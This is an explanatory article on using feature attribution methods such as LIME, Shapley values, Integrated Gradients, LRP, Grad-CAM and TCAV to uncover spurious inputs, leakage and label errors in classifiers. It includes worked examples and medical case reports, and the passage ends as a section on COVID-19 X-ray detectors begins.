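# Using feature attribution to find spurious inputs and training-data faults in classifiers

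## How a classifier can score well for the wrong reasons

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input, such as a text, an image or a patient record, to one of several classes. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on examples that they kept out of training, but a model can reach high accuracy by relying on something in the data that has no lasting connection with the answer. Feature attribution methods help people check for this by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the model's decision. A person can then ask whether the decision rested on sensible grounds.

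In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to distinguish posts in the "Atheism" and "Christianity" classes of 20 newsgroups, a long-used benchmark collection of posts to internet discussion groups. The classifier was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes, and its inputs were single words. It classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly. The researchers then collected 819 web pages on atheism and 819 on Christianity, and the classifier got 57.3% of them right. Random guessing would score about 50%.

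Attribution showed that the words that contributed most to one decision included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either class. "Posting" is part of the message header. It occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of the posts that contained it belonged to the Atheism class. "Posting" alone cannot explain a score of 94%, because nearly four in five posts lack it, so other words must also have contributed. Even without the headers, the classifier used the names of people who posted often.

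*LIME* (2016), a blog post on the attribution method, finds the same fault in another model, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with a test accuracy of 92.4%. The model correctly classified one post as Atheism, with a probability of 0.57. Removing the words "Host" and "NNTP" lowered that probability to about 0.31, which would have reversed the classification.

Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier on a version of the data from which they had removed, by hand, many of the words that would not generalise. It scored 88.6% on the newsgroup test and 69.0% on the web pages. Removing these words lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on the test that a developer would normally see and raised it by 11.7 points on new material, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse model. But the cleaned classifier still lost almost 20 points between newsgroups and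 web pages, so the removed words explain only part of the original classifier's drop from 94.0% to 57.3%. The remaining drop may come from unhelpful words still in the data, or from differences in style and vocabulary between web pages and newsgroup posts. The comparison does not separate these causes.

### Why the held-out test missed the fault

A developer usually splits the labelled data at random into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which checks whether it can handle examples it has not seen. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that this procedure assumes both sets come from the same distribution, which the random split is meant to ensure. The test guards well against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not against one that relies on a regularity running through the whole source,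 because a random split copies that regularity into both sets. *LIME* reports that in the newsgroup data, "Posting" occurred in 21.6% of training posts and almost 20% of test posts, but only twice in the Christianity class in each set.

Let *P* be the process that produced the collected data and *Q* the process that will produce the inputs the model receives in use. Held-out accuracy estimates the probability that the model's answer *f*(*x*) equals the true class *y* when (*x*, *y*) comes from *P*, but the user cares about that probability under *Q*. If the word "Posting" nearly always goes with the class Atheism under *P* and has no such link under *Q*, a model that relies on the word can be very accurate under *P* and inaccurate under *Q*. A larger test set from *P* does not help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy under *P*.

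Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small neural network trained on a toy problem, distinguishing pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing once the shapes moved elsewhere, so it had learned positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test can tell these rules apart only if its data differ systematically from the training data, as the web pages did for the newsgroup classifier. Often, though, a developer has no such data before the model goes into use, or does not know which difference to test for. Attribution is attractive in that case because it needs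 only the model and the examples already at hand.

Ordinary training does not prevent a model from preferring a header word to the content of a post. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on labelled inputs, with no indication of which inputs ought to matter. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, reports that models tend to favour relations that are easier to learn, and to favour an irrelevant input when it is less noisy than the relevant ones. The newsgroup data fit that description because writers in both groups share much of their vocabulary, whereas "Posting" appears almost exclusively in one class.

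### Terms for what can go wrong

"Posting" is a spurious input, meaning an input variable or pattern that predicts the target in the training data through a relation that does not hold reliably elsewhere. Authors differ on the exact definition. Grass is another example, for a model that recognises cows on pasture but fails on a cow on a beach. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces such relations to two origins. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do. Others come from the way people gathered the data, as would happen if only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature. More careful collection could remove the signature, but the link between waterbirds and water would remain unless someone deliberately sought out waterbirds on land.

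Sometimes an input correlates with the target because a third factor, called a confounder, influences both. In the survey's example, a bird's appearance and abilities determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so background and label are correlated although neither causes the other. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the spurious input itself. The survey recommends keeping the causal meaning, which directs attention to the source of the correlation.

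Leakage is information about the answer that is present in the training and test data but will be absent when the model is used. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, in *Leakage in Data Mining*, define it as information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the model. Their much-cited example is a patient identification number that predicted disease. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) gives a first-hand account of such a case from KDD Cup 2008, a competition to detect breast cancer from mammograms. The training data covered 1,712 patients, whose numbers fell into three separate ranges. The cancer rate was 36% in the lowest range and 1% and 1.7% in the other two. The test data had the same pattern. The organisers later explained that they had combined records from different periods to obtain more cancer cases. Rosset and Perlich's team added a feature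 built from the number to its model and won, so the leak raised the model's held-out score.

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, such as the move from newsgroup posts to web pages. A model's reliance on a spurious input often goes unnoticed until dataset shift causes errors. Shift can also hurt a model that relies on no spurious input, for instance when new documents use words that were absent from the training data.

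A label error is a simpler fault, in which the recorded answer is wrong, such as "cheetah" for a photograph of a tiger. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets and had five crowd workers check each flagged example. They estimate that at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong on average. In the 20 newsgroups test set, counting all its groups, they confirmed 82 errors among 7,532 documents (1.09%). That rate is far too low to explain the failure on web pages. Label errors can still inflate a score, because a prediction that matches a wrong label counts as correct in ordinary test accuracy. In image datasets, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did.

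A "corpus fault" is a defect in the data: leaked answers, wrong labels, or a collection habit that ties an irrelevant mark, such as the newsgroup headers, to one class. A model trained on a faulty corpus is not necessarily faulty, because it may ignore the mark. A reviewer, the person who inspects a model's attributions, may therefore reach different verdicts on the model and the data.

Researchers often call a model that succeeds by using a spurious input a "Clever Hans", after a horse exhibited in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to subtle, unintended movements of the questioner and the audience. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) apply the name to image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans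 Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, and argue that test-set error alone does not reveal this behaviour.

### The reviewer's inference

A review by attribution has four steps. The model makes a decision, a method attributes that decision to inputs, a person judges whether those inputs should matter, and the person then accepts or rejects the model or the corpus. Any one of these steps can fail even when the other three go well.

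A reviewer can miss a fault if the decisions they choose to review don't show it. If 22% of posts contain "Posting", a reviewer who draws ten posts at random has about an 8% chance of seeing none with the word. If only 1% of posts contained it, that chance would be about 90%. The reviewer could then miss the fault even if the attributions were accurate and their judgement sound.

The attribution itself may be wrong. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computes. An unfaithful one can hide a spurious input or point to one the model doesn't use. The form of an explanation also limits what it can show. LIME, the method used in the newsgroup example, estimates how much each part of an input contributes from the model's outputs on altered copies of that input. For images, the parts are patches. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no list of present and absent patches could explain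 a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

The reviewer must then judge whether the input is relevant, and Ribeiro and colleagues rely on people's prior knowledge of the subject for this. That is enough for "Posting", since anyone can see that a header line is no evidence about religion. The patient number is harder to judge. Rosset and colleagues argue that its use is illegitimate if patients were placed in a range because they had cancer. If the ranges instead happened to follow regions with different cancer rates, the information could be legitimate, though a model would do better to use the region directly. The attribution would be the same in both cases, with the patient number near the top, so a reviewer could tell them apart only by knowing how the records were compiled. Relevance also depends on the intended task, since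 a bird's background matters for classifying by habitat but not by anatomy. Geirhos and colleagues also point to image patterns that networks can use but that are almost invisible to people, and a reviewer may have no prior knowledge to apply to these.

A correct judgement about an input does not settle whether to reject the classifier or its training data. A classifier that sorted only posts from the same newsgroups, with the same headers, might still score about 94%, so rejecting it for that job would need some further reason, such as an expected change in the header format. If the corpus is rejected, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest removing leaked data or changing the training data, but deleting only the headers would have left the posters' names in place.

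Evidence on how well this chain holds comes from case reports on trained models, audits of whole corpora, theory, experiments with planted faults, studies of human reviewers, and attempts to fix the problems reviewers found.

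## How a decision is attributed to its inputs

Attribution methods explain one decision at a time, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call them local for that reason. They contrast them with global methods, which describe how a model behaves more generally. (Influence functions, which trace a decision to training examples, and the clustering of many attribution maps mostly serve audits of whole corpora.)

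The methods also differ in the access they need. Some need only queries, in which the reviewer submits altered inputs and records the model's outputs. Others need the model's internals, such as its weights, gradients or neuron values, which a hospital that buys a model from a supplier may not have.

Two methods can give different scores for the same decision without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind rests on choices about what to compare the input with and what it means for an input to be absent. A small invented classifier shows how much these choices matter. Let *P* be 1 if a post contains the word "Posting" and 0 otherwise, let *A* do the same for "atheist", and let the score be

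*s = −0.5 + 2.0P + 0.6A + 1.0PA*

A positive score means the classifier predicts Atheism, and a negative score means it predicts Christianity. The last term is an interaction, which adds 1.0 only when both words are present. The score is −0.5 for a text with neither word, 1.5 with "Posting" alone, 0.1 with "atheist" alone and 3.1 with both. Suppose the post under review contains both words. Its score is then 3.6 higher than the score of the empty text.

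The simplest approach is to delete one word at a time, which requires only querying the model. Deleting "Posting" lowers the score from 3.1 to 0.1, an effect of 3.0. Deleting "atheist" instead lowers it to 1.5, an effect of 1.6. These effects sum to 4.6, which is 1.0 more than the two words' combined effect, because deleting either word also removes their interaction, so it is counted twice.

### LIME

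LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues developed and the one behind the newsgroup example, also only needs to query the classifier. It first divides the input into interpretable components, which are words for a text and contiguous patches of similar pixels for an image. The classifier may work on something different, such as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). LIME then makes many altered copies of the input. In each copy, it keeps a random number of components and removes the rest, greying out the patches if the input is an image. It then records the model's score for that copy.

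Next, LIME weights each copy *z* by its closeness to the original input *x*, using

*π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)*

where *D* is a distance and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally, it fits a linear model *g* to the recorded scores by minimising

*Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²*

where *f* is the classifier and *z′* is the list of ones and zeros that records which components the copy kept. The coefficients of *g* are the attributions. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects *K* components with the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak inputs, and fits only those. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes for one image and a large neural network.

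For the two-word classifier, a linear fit that weights all four texts equally gives slopes of 2.5 and 1.1. The first slope is the average score with "Posting" (2.3) minus the average without it (−0.2). A linear model cannot reproduce the interaction, so this fit misses each of the four scores by 0.25. LIME, however, gives more weight to texts closer to the full text. If the full text has weight 1, the one-word texts 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the slopes become 2.8 and 1.4. As *σ* shrinks, they approach the deletion effects of 3.0 and 1.6. The slopes therefore depend on the user's choice of *σ* as well as on the classifier.

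A LIME score describes how the model's output changes, on average, when components are removed from texts like this one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear fit. They suggest measuring the fit's error on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's joint payoff among its members. Here the members are the inputs and the payoff is the change in the model's score. Write *v*(*S*) for the score when only the inputs in the set *S* are present. The Shapley value of input *i*, out of *d* inputs, is

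*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

with the sum running over all sets *S* that leave out *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to *S*. The first is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* when the inputs arrive in random order, so the formula gives the average contribution of *i* over all orders of arrival.

Two words can be added in only two orders. "Posting" adds 2.0 if it comes first and 3.0 if it comes second, so its average is 2.5. "Atheist" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 1.6 if it comes second, so its average is 1.1. The averages sum to 3.6, the whole change from the empty text, and the two words share the interaction equally.

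The usual case for Shapley values is that they alone satisfy certain reasonable requirements. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, consider explanations that give each input one number and add the numbers up. They require the total to match the model's output, an absent input to score zero, and an input's score not to fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. Only Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME's usual weights do not produce them, but Lundberg and Lee derive weights that do. Their version, Kernel SHAP, gives a copy that keeps *m* of *M* components the weight

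*(M − 1) / [ C(M, m) · m · (M − m) ]*

where *C*(*M*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* components from *M*. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, which forces the fit to match both exactly. The equal-weight fit does not, since it puts them at 2.85 and −0.75 instead of 3.1 and −0.5.

The equal-weight slopes match the Shapley values here because the model has only two inputs. Suppose the model had a third word and a term that added 1.0 only when all three words were present. Each word's Shapley value would include a third of that term, but an equal-weight fit over the eight possible texts would give each word a quarter. This fit produces Banzhaf values, another measure from game theory, which weights all combinations equally instead of all orders.

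Computing Shapley values exactly for *d* inputs takes 2^*d* evaluations, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. Beyond that, software usually estimates the values by sampling. TreeSHAP can still compute exact values for models built from decision trees, but it needs access to the trees.

Defining *v*(*S*) is harder, since most models cannot run with an input missing. The interventional value replaces absent inputs with values from other examples, regardless of what the present inputs are. The conditional value averages the model's output over examples that share the present inputs. Suppose "Posting" and "Host" always occur together, in 22% of posts, and a model's score is 2 for posts with "Posting" and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.44, so a post with both words scores 1.56 above average. Interventional Shapley values assign all 1.56 to "Posting", while conditional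 ones assign 0.78 to each word, because the presence of "Host" implies that "Posting" is also present.

A reviewer who took the 0.78 as evidence that the model uses "Host" would raise a false alarm by reporting reliance on an input the model does not use. Lundberg and Lee define their values conditionally but then offer approximations that treat inputs as independent, so the software can compute a different quantity from the one they define. Researchers disagree about whether to prefer the conditional or the interventional value. Sarpong and Commey cite some work that favours the interventional value because the conditional one confuses association with causation, and other work that objects to testing the model on combinations that never occur, such as a post with "Host" but not "Posting". The interventional value seems better for checking whether a model uses an input, provided that the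 model's behaviour on such combinations is not misleading.

### Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures how much the score would change if each input changed by a tiny amount. Computing it normally requires access to the model's internals, but one backward pass through a neural network gives the gradient for every pixel at once. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write the resulting map for class *c* as

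*M(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂x*

where *S* is the score for *c*. These maps tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that people cannot tell apart. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image *n* times and averages the *n* maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well in their examples, and going beyond 50 copies changed little.

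Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye because they had no correct maps to compare against. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case a cleaner map would be easier to read but less faithful. They also found ImageNet maps clearer when they plotted absolute values, but this display choice discards the difference between evidence for and against a class.

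Gradients have another weakness, called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU, a common component of neural networks, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at *x* = 2 is therefore zero, even though *x* is responsible for the whole rise from *f*(0).

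Their solution, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline *x′* that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

*IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα*

In practice this takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. If *P* and *A* in the two-word classifier can vary between 0 and 1, the gradient for "Posting" is 2.0 + *A*, which rises from 2.0 to 3.0 along the path. Its average, 2.5, is the attribution for "Posting", and the attribution for "Atheist" is 1.1. The gradients at the post itself are 3.0 and 1.6, the same values that deletion gives.

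Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose the function is min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the baseline is zero and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley approach splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type with certain properties, but later work found counterexamples, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports. That paper supplies four repaired sets of conditions, which still leave the user to choose a baseline.

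The choice of baseline can hide a fault. If the baseline is a text that already contains "Posting" but not "atheist", Integrated Gradients gives "Posting" 0 and "atheist" 1.6, because only "atheist" changes along the path. This correctly explains why the post scores higher than that baseline, but it doesn't help a reviewer looking for header words. Similarly, with a black baseline for images, the factor (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) is zero for every black pixel, so a black watermark would score zero however much the model relied on it.

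### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the amount at each neuron its relevance. A neuron *k* divides its relevance *Rₖ* among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

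*Rᵢ = Σₖ [ aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ ] · Rₖ*

Here *aᵢ* is the output of neuron *i* and *wᵢₖ* is the weight of its connection to *k*. Relevance is conserved, so each layer's total equals the output score. Positive relevance at an input counts as evidence for the class, and negative relevance as evidence against it. LRP needs the weights and the neuron outputs, and is best suited to showing how the network computed a particular score. It also works on text. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes how LRP gives each input variable a separate score for every possible class.

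Conservation alone does not make the scores meaningful. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that conserves relevance perfectly but assigns every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input could count against it. They define LRP as a set of constraints, and the algorithms that satisfy them can differ greatly. Suppose a network computes the interaction between the two words with a neuron that outputs ReLU(*P* + *A* − 1), and this neuron has received a relevance of 1.0. The formula above gives each word 0.5, splitting the interaction as Shapley values do. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses a version that divides by the neuron's whole input, including the constant −1, plus a tiny number to avoid division by zero. That version counts the interaction twice, as deletion does, giving about 1.0 to each word and −1.0 to the constant.

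*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that in networks built from ReLUs, the basic rule reduces to roughly the gradient multiplied by the input, with an implicit reference of zero. As a result, the basic rule fails to avoid saturation in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, who credit LRP with avoiding it. At *x* = 2 in that example, the hidden neuron outputs 0, so it receives no relevance and *x* scores 0. They also criticise LRP because it can give different attributions to two networks whose outputs are identical for every input. A reviewer could then accept one network and reject the other.

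LRP also needs a propagation rule for each kind of operation in the network, so applying it to new designs is laborious. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses this by running the propagation on the backward computation graph, the record of operations that frameworks such as PyTorch keep for calculating gradients.

### What a reviewer would conclude from the scores

The table sets out the results for the two-word classifier.

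| Method | Needs | "Posting" | "atheist" | Suited to asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | Queries | 3.0 | 1.6 | What happens if this word alone goes? |
| Linear fit, equal weights | Queries | 2.5 | 1.1 | What is the word's average effect over all four texts? |
| Linear fit, nearby texts favoured | Queries | 2.8 | 1.4 | What is its average effect near this post? |
| Shapley values | Queries | 2.5 | 1.1 | How should the words share the change from the empty text? |
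| Gradient at the post | Internals | 3.0 | 1.6 | How sensitive is the score to small changes? |
| Integrated Gradients, empty baseline | Internals | 2.5 | 1.1 | How does the score build up from the empty text? |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with "Posting" | Internals | 0 | 1.6 | Why does this post outscore one with only "Posting"? |

Every row except the last would lead a reviewer to suspect, correctly, that the classifier relies mainly on a header word. But the rows support different conclusions beyond that. From the Shapley values, the reviewer can conclude that "Posting" accounts for 69% of the change in score from the empty text. But subtracting its value of 2.5 from the score of 3.1 doesn't predict the score after removing the word. It gives 0.6, while the true score is 0.1, barely on the Atheism side. The deletion effects predict that score correctly, but adding them gives the wrong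 score for removing both words, −1.5 instead of −0.5.

The score for "atheist" is also easy to misread, because part of it depends on the header word "Posting". "Atheist" is plainly relevant and gets 1.1 or 1.6, but without "Posting" it would add only 0.6. The model's most serious fault is that it would classify a post with the header word and nothing about religion as Atheism. Deleting "atheist" shows this, because the model's score is still 1.5.

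A different classifier, with the score −0.5 + 2.5*P* + 1.1*A* and no interaction, would give this post the same score and the same Shapley values, but deleting "Posting" would lower the score to 0.6 instead of 0.1. Querying all four texts would reveal this difference, which the Shapley values don't show. For inputs with too many combinations to query, Sarpong and Commey describe extensions of Shapley values and Integrated Gradients that also score pairs of inputs.

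### Regions, tones and concepts

Scores for single pixels are hard to read, so reviewers of image classifiers often use maps of larger regions. Grad-CAM produces these for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly it responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the feature maps *Aᵏ* from the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to complex patterns but the grid still preserves their location. They compute the gradient of the class score *y* with respect to every cell of each map and average it over the map's *Z* cells to get a weight:

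*αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ*

Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

*L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )*

The resulting map shows which regions raised the score for the class. Computing it takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but requires access to the network's internals. The map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, so a small tag in the corner of a photograph might fall in the same cell as part of the object. Setting negative values to zero also removes evidence against the class, so a mark that lowers the score for a diagnosis would not appear on the map for that diagnosis. To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the map by a sharper, gradient-based one.

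Refining the grid does not help when the model relies on a property that has no location. For the classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out one patch leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so the score may hardly change. A reviewer would see a faint, even map or a few arbitrary patches, and might wrongly conclude that the model had recognised an old car. Word lists have the same limitation for a text classifier that relies on the length of a post or the order of its words. In LIME, the reviewer could choose a different component, such as one that switches the whole photograph between sepia and full colour, but would have to suspect the tone first.

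*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which is designed to test suspicions of this kind. The reviewer defines a concept by supplying examples. To test for sepia, the reviewer would collect a set of sepia photographs and a set of random ones, run both through the network, and record the neuron outputs at some layer *l*. The reviewer would then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of outputs. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the sepia set.

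For each image *x* of the class under review, TCAV calculates how the class score *h* changes when the network's internal state moves slightly in that direction:

*S(x) = ∇h(fₗ(x)) · v*

Here *fₗ*(*x*) is the set of neuron outputs at layer *l*. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which *S*(*x*) is positive. If it were 0.9 for "retro" and sepia, a small shift towards sepia would raise the "retro" score for 90% of the retro images. TCAV therefore measures an effect across a whole class, unlike the other methods, and it needs access to the network's internals.

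Even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. They confirmed that, in two widely used image networks, red matters for classifying fire engines and stripes matter for classifying zebras. In some experiments, they defined a concept with as few as 30 images from a search engine.

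The score counts only the direction of each effect, so a concept that raises every image's class score by a negligible amount gets the maximum of 1. The vector can also pick up whatever else the example images share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because the example photographs contained suits. A sepia set made up of genuinely old photographs would mix tone with old clothes and old cars. Kim and colleagues also train vectors to separate two chosen concepts instead of one concept from random images. A reviewer could use this to compare the same photographs in sepia and in full colour, so that the sets differ only in tone.

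## Case reports: faults found in trained models

Many reports of classifiers that relied on the wrong input come from medicine. Such a report is evidence that a reviewer can discover a fault through attribution only if the attribution gave the first sign of it. If researchers already knew from a test at another hospital that something was wrong, the attribution at most helped them identify the fault.

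### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each input a single weight. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case (here, a patient who died) above a randomly chosen negative one, and random guessing gives 0.5.

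The team became suspicious because of a different model trained on the same data, which learned readable if-then rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract, the team asked doctors about the rule, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide admissions might therefore send home patients with asthma, whose lower death rate depended on being admitted.

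A held-out test could not have exposed this fault, because the pattern was real and using it improved the score. Even a test at another hospital would not have revealed it if doctors there treated asthma patients the same way. Finding it required a readable rule and people who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, because a less accurate model had learned this rule, but nobody demonstrated it. The team could have corrected the networks for asthma, but rejected them because it could not tell what else they had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same rule about asthma, but the team could see the weight and change it.

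Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a more accurate kind of readable model:

*g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)*

Here *E*[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, and *g* converts it to a scale on which contributions add up. Each *fⱼ* depends on one input and each *fᵢⱼ* on a pair, so a reviewer can plot every term. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk.

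These plots show exactly how the model computes its predictions, so the reviewer does not need to check whether they are faithful. The asthma case therefore supports reading a transparent model, but it does not test methods such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, which explain opaque models.

In the plots, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but they left this to further investigation. The heart-rate plot barely changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute. A check of the data showed that no patient had a recorded value in that range, apparently because the records stored normal heart rates as 0.

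### Hospital identity in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. A model trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same hospitals, but 0.815 on images from an Indiana hospital network.

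The internal score was suspicious because it was higher than the network's AUC on either hospital's images alone, which was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The likely reason is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. About nine in ten pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others came from NIH. If one pneumonia image and one other image are drawn at random, there is roughly a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A model that only ranks Mount Sinai images above NIH images gets all of those pairs right, and half of the pairs from a single hospital. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for this rule.

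Pneumonia rates probably differed partly because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and many of them were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports may also have contributed, because it counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The study's attribution maps, which were made for this second network, highlighted the corners of the image, especially a metal token that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would probably not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, they found that about 36 regions, on average, were each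 enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

Later accounts give the maps a larger role. DeGrave (2024) writes in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that subgroup analyses and attribution maps uncovered a pneumonia model's reliance on hospital identity, which the model inferred from the side markers. The original maps show only that a network can recognise the hospital from such markers, not that the pneumonia network did so.

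The stronger evidence came from an experiment on the training data. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
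| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did internally, and its external score was highest when the hospital did not predict the diagnosis at all. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that source had only 39 pneumonia images, and the 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if networks learn to use hospital identity when it helps predict the diagnosis. The experiment does not show which parts of an image they use to recognise the hospital.

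Training at a single hospital would not necessarily remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken in inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates (41.1% and 32.8%). The researchers noticed the visible differences between the two sets of images only when they inspected them by hand.

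### COVID-19 detectors

During the pandemic, many groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed that several of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources would separate the classes perfectly.

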